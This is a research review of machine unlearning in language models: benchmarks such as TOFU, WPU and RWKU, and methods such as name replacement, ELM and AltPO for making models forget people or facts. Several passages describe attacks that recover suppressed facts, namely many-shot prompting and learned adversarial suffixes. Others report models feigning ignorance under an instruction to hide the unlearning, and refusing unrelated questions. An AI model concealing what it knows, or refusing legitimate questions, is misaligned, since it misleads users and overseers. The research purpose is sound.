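The same group turned this data into a public competition. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), 24 teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on documents the teams had never seen. The organisers kept these documents private because a team that had them could fine-tune OLMo on the retain half and submit the retrained model.

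A third of the final score came from a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses the model's loss on a passage to guess whether the model trained on it. The attacker compares biographies from the forget set with similar ones the model never saw. If unlearning has worked, the attacker does no better than chance. Unlearning can fail by leaving the forget-set biographies more likely than the unseen ones or by making them less likely, because either difference helps the attacker tell them apart. In the LUME experiments, gradient difference made them too unlikely after the seventh pass.

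The competition's ranking depended heavily on its controls. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the team ZJUKLAB scored 0.944 out of 1 for forgetting the right documents and keeping the others, the best of the top five. But it scored only 0.048 on the attack, so the attacker could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and it finished second. The team SHA256 would have come first with an overall score of 0.711, but its model's MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275, and the organisers excluded any model below 0.371. AILS-NTUA won with 0.706.

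FAME, a benchmark of fictional actors, has questions in five languages. It also lets researchers choose single facts about an actor for the model to forget, whereas in TOFU the model must always forget everything about a person.

### Are facts from fine-tuning easier to forget?

The model learned about all these invented people through brief fine-tuning at the end of training, whereas it learned about Stephen King from a huge number of documents over months of pretraining. Maini and colleagues accept this weakness in exchange for control. Sondej and colleagues avoid TOFU because they think facts inserted by fine-tuning may make forgetting look more durable than it is.

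Part of the difference comes from how often a fact appeared in the training data, and *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) isolates that part. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 fake biographies and included one group's biographies ten times as often as the rest. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, and the models could then answer questions about the other half with about 80% accuracy. Then they trained the models to unlearn one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only questions and answers.

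With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on the employer questions fell below 20% for frequent and infrequent people alike. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more for the frequent group. Larger models kept more of the biographies, even as their answers to questions got worse. Refusal tuning left the completions almost unchanged in both groups, at 98% or higher, which fits its poor results on fill-in-the-blank sentences in RWKU.

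Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on real facts in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often a country appeared near its capital, or a book near its author, and again found that frequent facts were harder to remove. Sometimes the model stopped naming the right capital but still recognized it in a true-or-false test, where its score never fell below 99% of the original value. If this carries over to people, success on TOFU's invented authors is weak evidence that a method would work on King, and somewhat stronger evidence that it would work on the woman with one article.

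The result may not carry over exactly. The small models made a hundred passes through their training data, so they had probably learned even an "infrequent" person well, but another model may be trained on the woman's article only once or twice.

A newer benchmark, UNLamb, comes closer to comparing the two kinds of learning, though it may not have been designed to. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sort 11,600 questions by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. They fine-tune each model on all the questions, then make it forget either the rarest or the most popular. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 0.05 on the rarest 15% and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. So it learned nearly all the rare facts during fine-tuning, as models do with TOFU's invented authors, but already knew many of the popular ones.

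Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. Their results for 10% forget sets look like this (ROUGE-L, where "other facts" belong to neither forget set):

| Method | Facts to forget | Score on those facts | Score on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Rare | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Before unlearning | Popular | 1.00 | 0.99 |
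| Gradient ascent | Rare | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | Popular | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| NPO | Rare | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| NPO | Popular | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Removing the popular facts did more damage to the model's other knowledge. But the popular facts also faded much further under the same settings, and more forgetting usually means more damage. The runs with 15% forget sets allow a rough comparison at similar levels of forgetting. Gradient ascent with a low learning rate brought the popular facts down to 0.50 and left other facts at 0.84. The closest run on rare facts, which used gradient difference, brought them down to 0.45 and left other facts at 0.73. This suggests that, for a similar amount of forgetting, removing popular facts from LLaMA did if anything less damage to its other knowledge than removing rare ones.

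The results were different for Gemma 7B, a model from Google. Gradient ascent lowered its score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85, while its score on rare facts fell from 0.46 to 0.25. The Gemma result therefore supports the finding by Krishnan and colleagues that frequent facts are harder to remove, and the LLaMA result does not. Neither study presents the same fact to a model equally often in pretraining and in fine-tuning, which is the experiment needed to test the objection. Until someone runs it, TOFU is best used to rule methods out. A method that cannot remove twenty authors whom the model learned about in a few minutes of fine-tuning is unlikely to do better with a person it learned about in pretraining.

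### When one model writes and grades

These benchmarks use GPT-4 at nearly every stage. In RWKU it writes the questions but does not mark the answers. In TOFU it invents the authors and writes the questions and the false answers. Any oddity in the false answers affects the unlearned and the retrained model alike, so much of it cancels out when the two are compared. WPU is more exposed to GPT-4's oddities because GPT-4 writes the questions and also grades the responses. GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 3 for how well it protects the target's privacy and how well it is written, and judges whether the model declined to answer.

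A grader will miss errors that come from blind spots it shares with the writer. If GPT-4 misreads a Wikipedia page and records the wrong post for Wattenbach, it will later grade responses against that mistake. Its own knowledge of the person can also affect its grades. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave low quality scores to fluent, relevant responses that got the facts wrong, although that score is supposed to ignore correctness. This would have lowered the scores of models that had forgotten the person. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the full name with the surname before GPT-4 rated quality, which stopped it from checking the facts but still let it detect a response about the wrong person. When GPT-4 judged refusals, they replaced the name with "XX".

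They also repeated the grading with Llama 3.1 70B and got consistent results, so GPT-4's bias toward its own phrasing probably doesn't explain the ranking of methods. But GPT-4 also wrote the questions and reference answers, and a mistake in them would affect both sets of grades. Llama 3.1 70B might also favour the style of Llama-2-7b-chat, the model under test, because the two belong to the same family. The ROUGE-L scores in WPU are a partial check because they involve no grader, but they depend on the same reference answers. Someone could check a sample of the 476 forget questions against the Wikipedia pages in a day or two.

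## Can a model that knows a person write as if it did not?

A model that knows Stephen King can respond in three ways when asked to write about him as if it didn't. It can decline, invent a life for him, or write what a model that had never seen his name would write, which is the only response that matches the retrained model's.

A single biography by a model pretending not to know a person may look just like one by a model that doesn't know them, so the difference shows only over many biographies. Suppose a model that had never read about King would place him in Maine in 1% of its biographies. If a model that knows him does so in 20% while pretending not to, its knowledge is affecting the text. If it never does so in ten thousand biographies, its knowledge is still affecting the text, because a model can hardly avoid Maine that reliably without knowing that Maine is the right answer.

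A model that knows nothing about a person can still strongly prefer some answers to others. Liu and colleagues found this when they examined a retrained model on TOFU's invented authors, whom it had never read about.

### What an instruction leaves in place

An instruction to pretend not to know a person changes the prompt but not the model's parameters, so the name "Stephen King" still triggers the associations the model learned in training. The instruction makes some continuations less likely, especially those it clearly rules out, such as King's real birthplace, but it may have less effect on the general outline of his life. For example, the model could describe King as a novelist from Ohio, born in 1949, who taught school until his first success. The state and year would be wrong, but the profession, country, era and years of teaching would be right.

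A model can write some true details about a person without remembering them, because the name suggests them or the introduction in the prompt supplies them. Jin and colleagues print a one-sentence introduction for King, probably the one used in the prompt, which calls him "an American author, renowned as the 'King of Horror'". Only true details that go beyond the name and the prompt are evidence that the model is using what it remembers.

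### Telling a model to forget

Jin and colleagues tested the plainest instruction, in-context unlearning, on questions rather than biographies. Besides telling the model to answer as if it had never known the person, the prompt adds, "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." The scores are ROUGE-L, out of 100:

| Questions | LLaMA3 before | LLaMA3 with instruction | Phi-3 before | Phi-3 with instruction |
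|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 85.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Direct | 76.4 | 1.9 | 47.4 | 34.6 |
| Adversarial | 77.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 | 32.2 |
| All about the target | 79.6 | 12.8 | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Neighbouring facts | 90.7 | 55.7 | 58.3 | 54.0 |

On LLaMA3, the instruction beat every method that involved training. It was much less effective on Phi-3, and Jin and colleagues think this is because the smaller model is worse at following instructions.

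The score of 1.9 on direct questions is suspiciously low. A model that knew nothing and guessed would sometimes get a word right, so a score this close to zero suggests refusals, and most of the printed answers are refusals. They also spread to things the model should still have known. With Mark Cuban as the target, LLaMA3 no longer gave AudioNet as the original name of his company Broadcast.com. It also sometimes revealed facts it was supposed to act as if it did not know. When asked to fill in Warren Buffett's birth year, it correctly wrote 1930.

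Jin and colleagues also measured something closer to what the model would write: its loss on passages about the target and on unrelated passages. A higher loss means that the text is less predictable to the model. Under the instruction, LLaMA3's loss rose from 226.7 to 247.1 on the target passages and from 230.4 to 258.4 on the unrelated ones. Both became harder to predict, but the target passages remained easier, and the gap widened from 3.7 to 11.3. If the model had lost its knowledge of the person, the target passages should have become harder to predict relative to the unrelated ones.

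### Novice minus expert

The same paper turns the pretence into arithmetic. In representation engineering, the control vector that steers the model is the difference between its activations under the "novice" prompt (it doesn't know the person) and the "expert" prompt (it knows the person very well):

$$h_{\text{control}} = g_\theta(p_{\text{novice}}) - g_\theta(p_{\text{expert}})$$

Here $g_\theta(p)$ stands for the activations that the prompt $p$ produces. The researchers multiplied the vector by a strength of 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

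Steering lowered the score on the targets less than the plain instruction did (to 34.8) and did more damage to the model's other scores. LLaMA3's score on neighbouring facts fell to 42.6, the lowest of any method in the experiment, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 42.3 to 26.3. These drops, like the one on TriviaQA, suggest that the vector captured more than ignorance of one person. The steered model still named Taylor Swift's high school.

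### Under attack, and after training on the pretence

Liu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat a very similar instruction about the obscure people in WPU. They combined ROUGE-L with GPT-4's privacy rating into a score out of 100 for how well the replies concealed the facts. The model scored 82.9 in ordinary use. When they placed up to a hundred questions about other people before the real one, each with a helpful answer, the score fell to 5.0. A second attack appended learned vectors to the question, tuned to make the reply open with something like "Here's the answer to your question!", and lowered the score from 82.9 to 29.7. The model had retained the facts under the instruction, and enough examples of answering overrode it.

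The next baseline trains a copy of the model to give the instructed model's answers without seeing the instruction. It scored 84.2 in ordinary use, 89.5 under the first attack and 73.8 under the second, so training made the behaviour far more durable. But the trained model mostly learned to say "I don't know". Like the instructed model, it wrongly refused unrelated questions, even though its training included unrelated questions with correct answers to prevent this. In one sample the instructed model claimed to have no information about Donald Trump.

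On TOFU, the instructed model's answers often still contained the true facts, so Liu and colleagues had to discard every answer with a ROUGE-L score of 0.4 or more before training on the rest. The same precaution would make sense for invented biographies, but it requires a list of the true facts. A word-matching score also detects the name "Portland" more easily than details of a childhood that hint at New England.

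### Forgetting what happened after a date

Researchers who test forecasting have a related problem. They want to measure how well a model predicts events, but its training data already covers most events with known outcomes. Some researchers therefore tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, though, as with King, the knowledge is still in the weights.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They tested three kinds of question: facts that changed, such as who is president of the United States; the meaning of a word at the earlier date ("TikTok" in 2010 should be the sound of a clock); and things that a later event affected. For the third kind, a model with a 2018 cutoff should say, for example, that the Tokyo Olympics take place in 2020, because the pandemic that moved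 them to 2021 had not happened yet. Averaged over three models, the instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases for facts, 70.0% for meanings and 19.2% for affected events.

A request for a biography looks most like the third kind, because it doesn't name the facts that the model should hide, and all of them bear on the answer. But the 19.2% figure probably overstates how hard it is for a model to set aside what it knows. A model also fails if it doesn't work out that the Games run every four years, and inventing a birthplace takes no such inference. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded on 72.3% of these questions with one of the prompts, against 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

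The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models state their own cutoff in a short sentence before answering. On a filtered version of the affected-events questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 64.6%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because reasoning step by step brought up the facts that the model should have ignored. Anyone generating biographies could easily adapt the first method by having the model begin by stating that it has never heard of the person.

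Asai and colleagues also asked models whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the knowledge cutoff set at or before each event. Their best prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's average success from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer is always "No", so a prompt that merely makes the model deny more would also score well. The neighbouring facts in RWKU show that this is a real danger.

### Comparing pretence with real ignorance

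None of these success rates shows how a truly ignorant model would answer. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares feigned with true ignorance, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the others resolved after the latest. When told to use only knowledge from before 2023, the models had to feign ignorance of the outcomes in the first group, but they were truly ignorant of those in the second. Forecasts were graded by the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

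The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups' scores, which would have been similar if the pretence had worked. Human forecasters found the groups about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243), so difficulty does not explain the rest of the gap. Questions about the last quarter of 2024 fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but outside GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, even though GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions new to both models.

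The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics, and Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to suppress. If so, knowledge of King is harder to suppress than knowledge of a woman with one Wikipedia article. In the models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning texts mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064). Likewise, a search could find no true facts in a biography that is still biased towards them.

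Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compare a model's answers with those of a copy that lacks some of the information. They asked for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. When GPT-4.1 had these details, the odds it gave to "yes" differed from the odds it gave without them by a factor of about 47 (3.85 in log-odds). When the researchers gave it the details and asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them, the difference grew to a factor of about 10,000 (9.24 in log-odds).

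The same request did reduce the bias between groups somewhat. So GPT-4.1 corrected for what it knew, but this moved its answers further from those it would have given without that knowledge. An invented biography may also differ from what an ignorant model would write if the model avoids the true facts. Christian and Mazor note that people are also bad at feigning ignorance, even when they have an incentive to do it well.

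Their solution is to remove the details from the question and send it to a fresh copy of the model. This works because the details are in the prompt. But editing a prompt can't remove what the model learned about King from its weights, although replacing his name keeps the model from using it to retrieve that information.

### Characters and pupils who know too much

Role-play offers evidence from much newer models. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, put characters in scenes where somebody reveals the location of an object in a language the character doesn't understand, or out of earshot. A companion then asks what they said. Every scene has a twin with a different object and place, and the measure is

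$$D = \text{share of replies naming the scene's own fact} - \text{share naming the twin's fact}$$

Lucky guesses hit both equally often, so they cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models, $D$ was 67 percentage points for the foreign language and 72 for unheard speech. One character complained that it couldn't understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot. Most models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

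Five of six proprietary models, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked. So strong models can withhold a fact, at least when the prompt states it and labels it as unavailable to the character. A model pretending not to know King has no such labels to show which facts to withhold. Withholding can also fail easily. For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene description raised $D$ for unheard speech from 0 to 62. The remedy that worked for all the open-weight models was to keep the hidden fact out of the prompt.

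*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines a case where, as with biographies, the excess knowledge is in the model's weights. Teachers in training practise on models that play young pupils with set misconceptions, and the models sometimes do the arithmetic correctly when they shouldn't. The researchers took past slips by GPT-5.3-chat and replayed the teacher's question several times. In a subtraction exercise, the model slipped again in 61.7% of replays when it was given only the question, and in 90.0% when the earlier conversation was in its system prompt. Every case began as a known failure, so these are not overall error rates. A biography is a single request, so the lower figure may be more relevant, but 500 tokens offer many more chances to slip than one reply.

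Two other papers on simulated pupils draw different conclusions from the same problem. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict what a particular pupil will do next, which uses the model's knowledge instead of suppressing it. The equivalent for a biography would be to ask the model what someone who had never heard of King would guess from his name. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes changing what the model knows, since models prompted to act as novices drift towards expert answers. That does not help here, because anyone who could already make the model ignorant of King would not need the biographies.

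### Training towards the novice

A method can use the novice prompt without trusting it. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, also starts from an expert prompt and a novice prompt, but it compares the probabilities that the original model gives to each next word. It then trains the model towards this distribution:

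$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_{\text{novice}}, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_{\text{expert}}, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ the text so far, $c_{\text{novice}}$ and $c_{\text{expert}}$ the two prompts, and $\eta$ the strength. Words that the novice prompt favours become likelier, and words that the expert prompt favours become less likely. With made-up probabilities for King's birthplace, it works like this:

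| Next word | No prompt | Expert | Novice | Goal, $\eta = 1$ | Goal, $\eta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Any other town | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

In this example, the model imitates a novice poorly and still says Portland 60% of the time. But the method needs only a difference between the two prompts, and a higher $\eta$ magnifies that difference. If $\eta$ is high enough, the model will avoid Portland more than a model that didn't know the fact would. The method doesn't push the model toward or away from facts that both prompts make equally likely. If the novice and expert prompts both lead the model to call King an American author, it will keep doing so, much as shared words cancel out in DPO.

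ELM lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity from 71.3% to 32.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 63.7 to 61.6. Gandikota and colleagues trained on 5,000 real passages about biosecurity and on a retain set, so they did not have to write a forget set. To keep smaller models fluent, they add a step in which the model generates text from the erased distribution and is trained on it. This text may be the closest example in this literature of a model writing as if it did not know something.

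Gandikota and colleagues tested their method on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, and it may not work for people. A model can learn how a novice writes about biology because the web contains a lot of writing by beginners, but it has few examples of biographies by writers who had never heard of their subject.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies reports how often invented biographies still contain true facts. Jin and colleagues do not print any invented biographies. The closest figures are for short answers, forecasts and lines of dialogue, and range from almost no leakage to leakage in most replies.

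Zhang's twin scenes suggest a way to measure leakage. A researcher could have the model write many invented biographies of King, then many of a made-up American horror writer introduced the same way, and compare how often each set mentions Maine. If Maine turned up in 30% of the first set and 2% of the second, the 28-point difference would be leakage. A negative difference would mean that the model was avoiding the truth. The same subtraction would work for professions, decades and spouses, as long as the made-up name suggested the same country and era as the real one.

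TOFU would allow a stricter test, because it comes with retrained models. A researcher could tell a model trained on an invented author to write biographies of that author as if it did not know them, and have a retrained model that was not trained on that author write biographies of the same author. The researcher could then measure how much the two sets of texts differ.

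## What can be used instead of telling the model to pretend?

Instead of asking a model to pretend it doesn't know a real person, researchers can ask it about an invented one. If GPT-4 made up the name Paul Marston and a model has to continue "Paul Marston was born in", the model can only guess. Researchers can record that guess and train the model to give the same answer for Wilhelm Wattenbach, a real person. They can also show the model the true answer to a question about him and ask for a different one.

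### Harry becomes Jon

Name replacement for language models goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent had little success, probably in part because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its story. If Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is Harry", making "Harry" less likely mainly makes the model worse at using the phrase "my name is". If the text names Ron as Harry's best friend, making "Ron" less likely just moves the probability to "Hermione".

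The researchers tried to estimate what a model that had not been trained on the books would predict for each word. They used GPT-4 to list expressions peculiar to the novels in random passages and suggest a neutral replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The final list had about 1,500 entries. The researchers substituted the replacements into the text and recorded the original model's next-word predictions at each point. The model predicts "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but it might predict "art" if the name is replaced with a neutral one. They then fine-tuned the model to make the neutral predictions when given the original text.

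This method can teach the model to use names inconsistently. Because the altered text replaces Harry with Jon while the original text still says Harry, the model learns to write "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". Eldan and Russinovich saw such inconsistencies in practice and reduced them by leaving repeated names out of the training loss and lowering the scores of replacements whose originals had already appeared in the passage.

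They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, so that it would bring up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. Words that this "reinforced" copy favours are probably specific to the books, so they subtracted its preferences:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{replaced}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{replaced}}\right)$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, one for every possible next word. ReLU keeps positive differences and turns negative ones into zero, and $\alpha$ was 5. If "Ron" scores 6 in the altered text and 8 from the reinforced copy, its new score is $6 - 5 \times 2 = -4$. A word that scores 5 in the altered text and 3 from the reinforced copy keeps its score of 5. ELM makes a similar subtraction, but its expert is a prompt rather than a separately trained model like the reinforced copy.

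The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. On 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. Subtraction alone failed even on Harry's best friends. Replacement alone could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered scores on the general benchmarks more. About a third of the training text consisted of synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about the books.

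Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves, such as Hogwarts appearing in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) found removal "harder than reported". When asked in Russian who Harry Potter is, the model correctly describes a character from J. K. Rowling's novels, according to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). Its answers also contradict each other. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), one answer attributes *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty, and another says there is no Harry Potter series. For a real person, the invented facts would be a bigger worry than the contradictions. After unlearning, the model describes Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and it could just as easily give a private person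 a false career.

### A common cause

Liu and colleagues wanted to know why replacing a name works and what it approximates. They use three variables: the text so far ($X$), the next word ($Y$), and the facts of the person's life ($E$). For example, the text "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" continues with "Rantzau". The year and the town both come from the facts of Wattenbach's life, so those facts are a common cause of the text and the next word, which statisticians call a confounder.

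An ordinary language model has learned only from a world in which Wattenbach's life went as it did. Call those facts $e_0$. The model's prediction is then roughly $p(Y \mid X=x, E=e_0)$. Liu and colleagues want the prediction that depends on the text alone, which they write as $p(Y \mid do(X=x))$. The "do" means that somebody has simply put the text there, so that it carries no information about which life lies behind it. A standard result in causal inference, the back-door formula, gives

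$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The formula averages the next-word predictions under every life Wattenbach might have led, weighting each by how common that life is. The weight is $p(E=e)$, not $p(E=e \mid X=x)$, so the year 1819 in the text does not give extra weight to lives that began in 1819.

Nobody can train a model in each of these imaginary worlds. Liu and colleagues borrow the lives of other people instead:

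1. They change "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in the text to another name, such as "Paul Marston".
2. They add the line "Complete the following passage about Paul Marston" and record the model's probabilities for the next word.
3. Where the model expects Marston's name, they move that probability to Wattenbach's.

They repeat this with 20 names and average the results with equal weights. Then they train a copy of the model to match the average at every word of Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. Because only his name changes, what the model learned about Rantzau still affects the predictions, and the method needs no retain set.

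The added line matters because the rest of the page still describes Wattenbach. A German historian born in Rantzau in 1819 is easy to recognise under any name, and the line pushes the model towards the substitute. Without it, the trained model made up more answers and resisted attacks less well. Restoring the original name afterwards solves the "Jon" problem more cleanly than leaving names out of the loss. Liu and colleagues tested this step by skipping it and using famous people as substitutes. When asked for Dany Robin's birth name, one model gave Donald Trump's.

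The causal account does not fit every sentence. In "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", the name comes last, but the choice of Wattenbach determined which country the text mentions, so $Y$ influences $X$ and the formula no longer applies. Such cases should be rare in the training text because most Wikipedia sentences start with their subject.

The names depart further from the formula, which calls for the lives of real people. GPT-4 instead generated the 20 names at random, because lesser-known substitutes gave better forgetting. A model has no facts about an unknown Paul Marston, so it falls back on what is likely for a stranger. That arguably suits the purpose better than the real lives the theory calls for. The names are also a small and uneven sample. Six of the 20 look German, including Wilhelm Falk and Heinrich Pfeiffer, while others include Najaf Mansoor and Giovanni Carbone.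 Averaging over this list makes it harder for the model to infer from Wattenbach's name that he was German, even though the retrained model would infer this too.

### Three substitutes for Wattenbach

With three of the names and made-up probabilities, the calculation for "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" looks like this:

| Name in the text | Rantzau | Berlin | London | Rome | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
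| Wilhelm Wattenbach | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Paul Marston | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Heinrich Pfeiffer | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Giovanni Carbone | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Average of the three substitutes | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

Training moves the model from the top row to the bottom one. If Marston were the only substitute, the model would learn to place Wattenbach in London with a probability of 0.40. After averaging, no town gets more than 0.15. Moving the name back changes nothing at this point, because a surname is unlikely to follow "was born in". It matters at the start of the next sentence, where the model might predict "Marston".

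The same arithmetic may explain why averaging leads to refusals. Suppose someone asks where Wattenbach was born, and under each of three substitutes the model gives a probability of 0.50 to a different town and 0.30 to "I", the start of "I couldn't find any information". With any one substitute, the most likely answer is a town. In the average, each town drops to about 0.17 while "I" stays at 0.30, so the most likely answer becomes a refusal, even though nobody trained the model to refuse.

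### Fewer fabrications, or a closer match to the retrained model?

Liu and colleagues report that on WPU, the set of 100 little-known people, the fully averaged method led the model to say the information was unavailable in reply to over 90% of questions about the targets. A table in their appendix gives 84%. The higher figure may come from their main chart, which shows scores relative to the best method, so 84% would appear there as 95%.

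The same table shows how much each change contributed. A basic version of Eldan and Russinovich's name replacement produced such replies to 49% of questions. Adding the extra line and moving the name back raised this to 82%, still with one substitute. Averaging over 20 names added only two more points, though it helped more when the model had to forget just two people. (The basic version is a reconstruction without the reinforced copy, since the original code was unavailable, so it may understate how well the 2023 method works.)

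Liu and colleagues also varied the number of substitute names, with 30 runs at each setting. With more names, the model fabricated fewer answers and fewer runs went badly wrong. For example, when asked about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet, the model trained with one substitute calls him a Swiss-Italian physician of the 18th and 19th centuries. With 20, it apologises for finding nothing under that name and suggests a misspelling. It still correctly answers a question about a linked subject, the town of Montevarchi, naming wool and silk as its trades.

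The forgetting also held up under attack. The score for concealing facts was 86.4 out of 100 in ordinary use and 86.7 after up to a hundred helpful answers about other people. The same attack had reduced the plain instruction's score to 5.0. Appending learned vectors to the question had a larger effect, lowering the score from 86.4 to 75.8.

On TOFU the ranking reversed, and one substitute came closer to the retrained model than 20 did. Liu and colleagues had to replace book titles there as well as authors. A model can infer something about a book's contents from a title such as *Shale Stories* even if it has never seen the title, so GPT-4 supplied titles with a similar meaning, such as *Slate Tales*. When the model had to forget 20 authors, the versions with one substitute and with 20 both exceeded the usual 0.05 threshold for forget quality, which most of the other methods failed to reach.

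With a single substitute name, the model strongly prefers some answers over others, as the retrained model does. Averaging over many names weakens these preferences. Forget quality compares only how widely the truth ratios spread, not which false answer a model prefers, so a model can score about as well with one arbitrary set of preferences as with another. Averaging over many names is therefore better for getting the model to admit ignorance, while using few names is better for making it resemble the retrained model.

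Averaging does not help every method. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when told to answer as if it never knew about Harry Potter. Combining several such instructions gave worse results than using one. *DUET* suggests this is probably because different instructions make different next words likely, so averaging the predictions leaves no clear target for training. Predictions made with different substitute names also differ, but in details that the model isn't meant to learn.

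### Fictitious biographies, with predictions from elsewhere

These experiments trained the model on text from each target's Wikipedia page, but a person may not want to provide their details again to be forgotten. So Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write fictitious biographies of the targets and applied the same name replacement to them. The model forgot almost as much as it did with the real pages.

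This changes the purpose of an invented biography. In DPO, a biography that places King in Tucson pushes the model towards Tucson. Here the biography only provides sentences in which the target's name occurs. At each point the model learns the averaged prediction for the substitutes, whatever word comes next in the biography. If the text reads "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Leipzig", training pushes the model towards what it would expect for Marston, Pfeiffer and the rest, rather than towards "Leipzig". A true detail that slips into the biography is also less of a problem, because the model is not trained to reproduce the text.

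Liu and colleagues had another reason for trying this. Language models tend to rely on what they have memorised over the text they are given, but a model that had really forgotten Wattenbach should follow a false biography of him. They also suggest rewriting awkward documents in Wikipedia style, true or not, so that names come before facts.

The result is promising, but it comes from only one group of obscure people. Liu and colleagues do not report how many true facts GPT-4 left in its fictitious biographies. If there were many, the experiment still used some factual information. They also did not test biographies written by the target model, so it is unclear whether a researcher with only that model and a name could get the same result.

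### Asking for a different answer

Most questions have many wrong answers, so a model can give one without pretending not to know the right one. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) show the model a TOFU question with its true answer and ask for "another version of the answer with some alternate plausible facts". They leave worked examples out of the prompt because these biased the results. Their method, AltPO, generates five alternative answers to each question, then uses DPO to make each one more likely relative to the true answer. A retain term helps preserve what the model knows about TOFU's other fictional authors.

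One question is about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed. Three of the five alternative answers make them a florist and a chef, a dentist and a financial adviser, and an audiologist and a vet. The other two, which are word for word the same, make them a renowned chef and a leading scientist. For a second author, Rajeev Majumdar, four of the five alternatives suggest that one parent painted and the other wrote. That could be the true answer leaking through or the same invention repeated, and there is no filter to catch either.

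Results for forgetting 20 authors with Llama-2-7b-chat were as follows. "Sensible answers" is the share of replies about the forgotten authors that GPT-4o mini found coherent and consistent with the question:

| Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
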